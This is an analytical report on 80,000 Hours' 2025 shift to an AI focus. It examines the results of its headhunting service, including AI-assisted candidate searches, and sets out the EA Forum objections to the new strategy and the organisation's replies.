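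By 2023 80,000 Hours knew many more people and there were many more jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. The other reason was that quick results were appealing if AGI was near, so shorter timelines were already influencing decisions about programmes two years before the announcement.

The restarted service ran 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024, and the average list grew from 14 names to 31. From 2023 to the time of the review, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. More placements were probably still to come, since hiring can take months.

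Fifteen of the placements came in 2025. 80,000 Hours said these jobs probably would not have been filled otherwise, but its evidence shows only that in each case the employer had not been considering the person hired, who had not applied by another route. That person would probably not have got the job without the search, but the employer might well have hired somebody else. If so, the benefit of the search is how much more good the person hired does in the job than the runner-up would have done, minus the good the person hired would have done in another job, and a count of placements measures neither.

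Each search used to take a person two to five hours. In late April 2025, the team launched an automated version in which the hiring manager fills in a form, a language model draws up the list, and a staff member checks and sends it. A search could then take as little as five minutes of staff time. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter, against a previous record of 47. The main limit on the service was now the number of suitable jobs. 80,000 Hours called the quality of the automated lists relative to human ones "a big uncertainty".

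By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had moved its development effort from fully automated searches to human searches assisted by AI. It thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and it expected the human searches to improve the automated tool. This fits its general belief that a small number of people have most of the impact in important fields. If that belief is right, the number of searches was a poor target from the start. But 80,000 Hours didn't compare the lists from the two kinds of search, so the change may reflect either disappointing results from automation or a better idea of what employers wanted.

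In the assisted searches described in *Headhunting Product Specialist* (2026), an 80,000 Hours job advertisement, the headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes or reads the manager's comments on a first list, uses a language model to write criteria for scoring candidates, and then reviews the top 100 to 300 by hand. The return of human judgement did not reduce output for long. De Santis (2026) reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that there were 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter, nearly twice the number in the quarter when automation began. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, about three times as often as in a typical quarter. The service was receiving more requests than it could handle, so staff time had again become a limit.

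By then it had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. "Helped to place" is a looser description than the 2025 review used, and these figures come from advertisements written to attract applicants. 80,000 Hours has replaced its longer reviews with short updates every six months, but the latest on its list of organisational reviews is still for late 2025.

The database holds more than 16,000 people, but De Santis also reported that about half of those who eventually got the jobs had never been in it. Better searches of the database could not have found them, and 80,000 Hours was recruiting someone to widen it.

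## Objections to the shift and the replies

Most of the public argument about the new strategy took place in late March 2025, in the EA Forum comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement. Several of the critics worked on AI themselves or thought it the most important problem, but disagreed about what 80,000 Hours in particular should do about it. The most popular critical comment, by a user called Rockwell, scored 185, compared with 228 for the announcement. Many commenters also approved of the shift. Agustín Covarrubias had feared that the bigger EA organisations would respond too slowly to AI, and was glad that one of them had acted.

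### Whether the AI work should have had its own name

Rockwell thought the new direction valuable but wanted a spin-off or sister organisation to pursue it under another name. The old name would stay with a service for people interested in any cause, even if that service became much smaller. 80,000 Hours had advice refined over thirteen years, high search rankings and its readers' trust, which no young project could quickly match. Rockwell added that if AGI was five years away, the world would still need nuclear and biosecurity specialists doing their best work, including those who didn't believe in short timelines.

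Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one, but first had to decide what to do with their existing people, site and contacts. Fenwick added that a second site would leave the first understating how urgent they thought AI was. Fenwick agreed about nuclear and biological risks, and said work on them fell within the strategy wherever it mattered to a world with advanced AI. When Rebecca Herbst asked whether another organisation could take over the non-AI work, Fenwick answered that 80,000 Hours had no separate part to hand over.

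Jakob Lohmar reduced Rockwell's case to two premises: some EA organisation should give career advice across causes, and 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. A user called Jason then wrote the same argument with "AI risk" in place of "across causes", and it looked about as good. Jason thought the choice should depend on which gap somebody else could fill sooner. The brand took over a decade to build, which supports Rockwell's answer, but the staff already knew the AI field and could start at once, which supports Fenwick's. Rockwell's plan would have kept both advantages, but it needed a second team to run the old service, and Rockwell did not suggest one.

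80,000 Hours kept one name and one site. Koehler told another commenter that it would retain its general "impactful careers" branding while making its view of AI much more prominent. In September 2026, the site's main menu still began with the general career guide, followed by "AI careers". David Reinstein had warned that this approach could lead people to assume 80,000 Hours was covering global health careers and see no need for anyone else to do so.

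### Going all in on one cause

The objection from uncertainty came from zdgroff, who works full time on AI and whose best guess is that AI risk is the most pressing issue. He argued that ranking existential risks (threats of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) above all other causes seems to require longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It may also require what philosophers call fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a much likelier smaller one. He argued that anyone unsure of those views should put some weight on causes that do well without them. He also thought that shorter timelines had not clearly made AGI more dangerous, because there was evidence that AI would take off more slowly once it arrived.

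Robi Rahman objected that people don't need longtermism to care about an event that might kill everyone they know. Michael Dickens agreed but said that caring about extinction is easier to justify than ranking it first, because work against factory farming looks far more cost-effective in the near term. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though perhaps only with some concern for future beings. zdgroff called that argument reasonable and said he disagreed only mildly, but he still claimed the doubt was serious enough that an organisation that began as a general one shouldn't give AGI overwhelming priority.

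Koehler's better reply was about the division of labour. 80,000 Hours had long given existential risk more weight than EA as a whole did, while the rest of the movement went on supporting other work, and she thought this had probably been good. A movement can stay diversified even if each organisation in it specialises. But this argument fails if the other organisations copy the specialist, and zdgroff was worried because organisations like 80,000 Hours "set the tone for the community". Koehler and zdgroff disagreed less about AI than about how much influence 80,000 Hours has.

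Messinger, also replying to zdgroff, conceded that the shift could be a mistake because it might put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the size of AI risk or of other problems, or damage the movement's intellectual life in the long run. She wrote that the announcement alone did not fully make the case. The user JWS wanted the podcast to interview well-informed sceptics, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. JWS thought outsiders might otherwise suspect that the staff had settled on a convenient conclusion without understanding the arguments against it.

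### Whether AGI can go well at all

Geoffrey Miller wanted 80,000 Hours to emphasise AI risk but called its aim of helping the transition to AGI go well "catastrophically naive". He saw no credible route to solving alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or to enforceable global treaties in the time available, so he argued that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI development. He also accused it of doing a lot of harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies, which in his view used them to look responsible while racing ahead.

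Koehler replied that working out how a long pause might happen was within the strategy. She thought a solution to alignment was far from guaranteed but not that unlikely, and she was more pessimistic than Miller about persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology. Greg Colbourn had made a similar complaint, and Bowerman gave him much the same answer. Bowerman wrote that more time would be useful, but he doubted that a really effective pause was achievable. Colbourn then asked for an argument that the world could get through the arrival of AGI without a catastrophe, but had not received one in the thread by mid-April.

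Koehler did not respond to the charge about AI companies, the part of Miller's comment most specific to a careers organisation. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours had given a job at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person can accidentally do a lot of harm. It concluded that people in such jobs need to hold firmly to EA ideas, whereas Miller concluded that people shouldn't take the jobs.

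Maxtandy was more afraid of people keeping control of a superhuman AI than of them losing it, because if they went on eating meat, economic growth could raise the number of farmed animals to hundreds of trillions. Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours talks about AGI "going well" partly because it worries about harmful values becoming permanent, and that it had written about bad futures in which humans stay in charge.

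### Newcomers who arrive through other causes

Nick Laing argued that even if 80,000 Hours cared only about getting people into AI work, it would do better to put AI clearly first while helping readers weigh several worldviews and make up their own minds. Harnes said that people usually come to EA through global health or animal welfare and take AI seriously later, so a newcomer who meets AI first may find it too speculative and leave.

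Romain Barbe offered himself as an example. He had found EA while looking for ways to do good in his career, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI. He later organised the French translation of the career guide, and the largest share of his donations in the previous year had gone to AI.

The staff conceded much of this. Messinger called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though worth it overall, and argued that AI was no longer abstract to people who saw it everywhere. Koehler thought the audience might well shrink, but hoped to reach new groups, such as older people who respond more to urgency. Bowerman told Laing that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Laing replied that it still played an enormous role in bringing them in.

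Laing was right about the role 80,000 Hours plays in EA. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59.2% of respondents named it as important to their getting involved, ahead of personal contact with people in the movement, which came second at 45%. 80,000 Hours was also where 15.8% of respondents, and 24.6% of the newest members, had first heard of EA. Its share is inflated because it sent many people to the survey. Without them, 53.2% named it as important and 11.5% had first heard of EA from it. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives a sample of roughly 1,850 respondents for the survey's cause-priority results.

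It is harder to estimate how many people the movement will lose because of the shift. zdgroff cited an EA Survey finding that about 30% of people in the movement would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause. If 30% of those who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours had stayed away, the movement would have lost about 5% of its members, or 7% of its newest ones. This estimate is very rough. Some of the 30% care most about AI and would have joined anyway, and others would have arrived by another route, since respondents ticked nearly four influences on average. But the estimate also leaves out people like Barbe, who had no favourite cause yet and would have closed the page.

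The survey's results over time are somewhat reassuring for 80,000 Hours. The share of respondents who said the organisation was important to their involvement rose from about 20% in 2014 and 2015 to 59% in 2024, although it had ranked AI first since 2016. Putting AI at the top of a list evidently didn't drive newcomers away. But a visitor in those years could easily have missed how strongly 80,000 Hours felt about AI, and some people considered that a fault in itself.

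### How openly 80,000 Hours favoured AI

In 2024 critics on the EA Forum said that 80,000 Hours was already an AI organisation but didn't make this clear enough. One of them, who had assessed the organisation for possible donors, noted that the home page did not mention AGI and that anyone who clicked "Start here" had to read 22 paragraphs before learning that existential risks came first. This critic had taken a giving pledge in 2014 and read charity evaluations closely, yet had not realised how much the organisation focused on AGI. A defender replied that AI was plainly first on the list of pressing problems, and asked what harm came to a casual reader who got useful career advice without learning the organisation's priorities.

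The shift probably makes little difference to a reader of the career guide, but someone applying for an advising call may expect a neutral adviser. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, wrote that its introductory course ended by asking participants to apply for a call. The organisers had already begun to feel uncomfortable about this, because they presented the service as good for all kinds of EA careers while knowing that it leaned towards AI.

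By this standard the announcement was an improvement, and Neel Nanda defended it, arguing that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was far better to be honest about them. Laing disagreed. He wrote that before the shift, organisers could still send people to 80,000 Hours because it at least gave an impression of openness, but now "all roads lead to AI".

Jason separated two issues that Nanda and Laing had treated as one. An adviser must decide how far to follow or influence the client's values before deciding how much to disclose. A therapist who withholds personal opinions isn't being dishonest. 80,000 Hours was never quite that neutral (it would not have helped someone become an opera singer for the sake of opera), but Jason thought it had now moved further from shared decisions towards recruiting for the jobs it judged best. Nanda's point answers the complaint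 about disclosure but not Jason's. Ben Plaut asked the staff whether their main goal was to help people do the most good by the users' own standards or by the organisation's, and had received no answer in the thread by mid-April.

### The manner of the announcement

Laing's first complaint was that the post was upbeat and "tone deaf" towards people in global health and animal welfare. He also thought it left out the most serious costs, above all the loss of newcomers to EA. This was partly unfair, because the post acknowledged several costs, including that 80,000 Hours would do less to build the EA community. But it did not discuss how many people might never find EA as a result, a cost that readers raised repeatedly.

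Bowerman apologised to Laing and said he wished he had "done more to mitigate the hurt this update could cause". He later wrote that he would have liked to include more of the mood of a comment by Conor Barnes, a member of the job board team, who had expressed sympathy for friends who felt left behind. Koehler took some of the blame. She had reviewed the post before publication, mostly for clarity and brevity, and said she wished she had also done more to show how much thought had gone into the trade-offs. 80,000 Hours had no dedicated communications staff. When Bowerman set out the plans for each programme two weeks later, he called it "an unspeakable travesty" that so much preventable suffering went unaddressed.

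None of these apologies covered the lack of consultation. Plaut did not want a public vote, but found it odd that a small staff had made a decision likely to change the whole movement based on its own views. Jason was less concerned. He thought organisations have a special duty to share control of things that only one body can sensibly run, such as the EA Forum, but that career advice isn't one of them. He too would have liked more notice.

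Jason's distinction is a good argument that 80,000 Hours did not need anyone's permission, but it could easily have given notice. According to Messinger, it had been discussing the change for more than a year. A public warning a few months ahead would have given other advice services time to expand and group organisers time to rewrite their courses.

### A condition for going back

On 30 March a user called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if short timelines turned out to be wrong. The trigger might be annual investment in AI falling below some number of billions of dollars, or models failing to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. People working on other causes would then know that the emergency was not permanent. Five days earlier, an anonymous account had asked when the organisation would identify its promised warning signs, whether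 it would publish them, and how likely it thought the change was to be wrong. Nobody from 80,000 Hours had answered either comment in the thread by mid-April.

Both suggested triggers have weaknesses. Investment can stay high while progress stalls, and a model can pass a benchmark without being much use at a real job. The triggers also test only the timelines, not the rest of the case for the strategy.

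80,000 Hours nevertheless hinted at a better condition when it called covering AI safety well a "first priority", which implies that other priorities would follow. It could have described what covering AI well would look like and promised to reconsider other causes once it had done so. Without a published condition, outsiders also can't judge later developments. For example, when 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", nobody could check whether its staff would have counted that as a warning sign in March 2025.

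Harnes also worried that 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Siebe Rozendal asked why people so rarely consider the credibility to be gained from having been right early. Koehler accepted the risk. She wrote that slow progress would probably be bad for the organisation's impact but good for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated its uncertain views at the time.

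### Who would serve everyone else

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports local groups, did not make the same shift. Oscar Howie, chief of staff to CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, restated its "principles-first" approach, which treats EA as a way of asking how best to help others, rather than as AI safety or any other single answer. Howie thought 80,000 Hours was applying the same principles and reaching a different conclusion, and he expected CEA to fill some of the gaps left by the shift.

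Ula Zarosa suggested that CEA quickly set up its own job board, articles and advising for all causes. Robinson replied that he wanted these to exist, but that CEA had neither the staff nor the infrastructure for them. He hoped Probably Good, which had just announced it was restarting its advising, would take on much of the work.

Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours similarly suggested that local organisers give students a menu of advising services and keep using the career guide, with a warning about what it might overlook. One organiser, akash, said his group's introductory course now required one-to-one career conversations, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. He would keep assigning the guide but recommend the job board mainly to people interested in AI. Barnes described a rough split between job boards, with 80,000 Hours covering existential risk, Probably Good leaning towards global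 health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covering animal welfare.

Alternatives existed in March 2025, and Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, found Probably Good's website much better than when he had last looked. But it was unclear whether they could take on everyone who would once have gone to 80,000 Hours. Laing called them minnows by comparison, and a student who has never heard of Probably Good won't search for it by name.

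The organised EA movement did not shrink in the first year after the shift. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* (February 2026) that 25% more people had engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025. This is evidence against a sudden collapse, but many of those people could have discovered EA through 80,000 Hours before it changed course.
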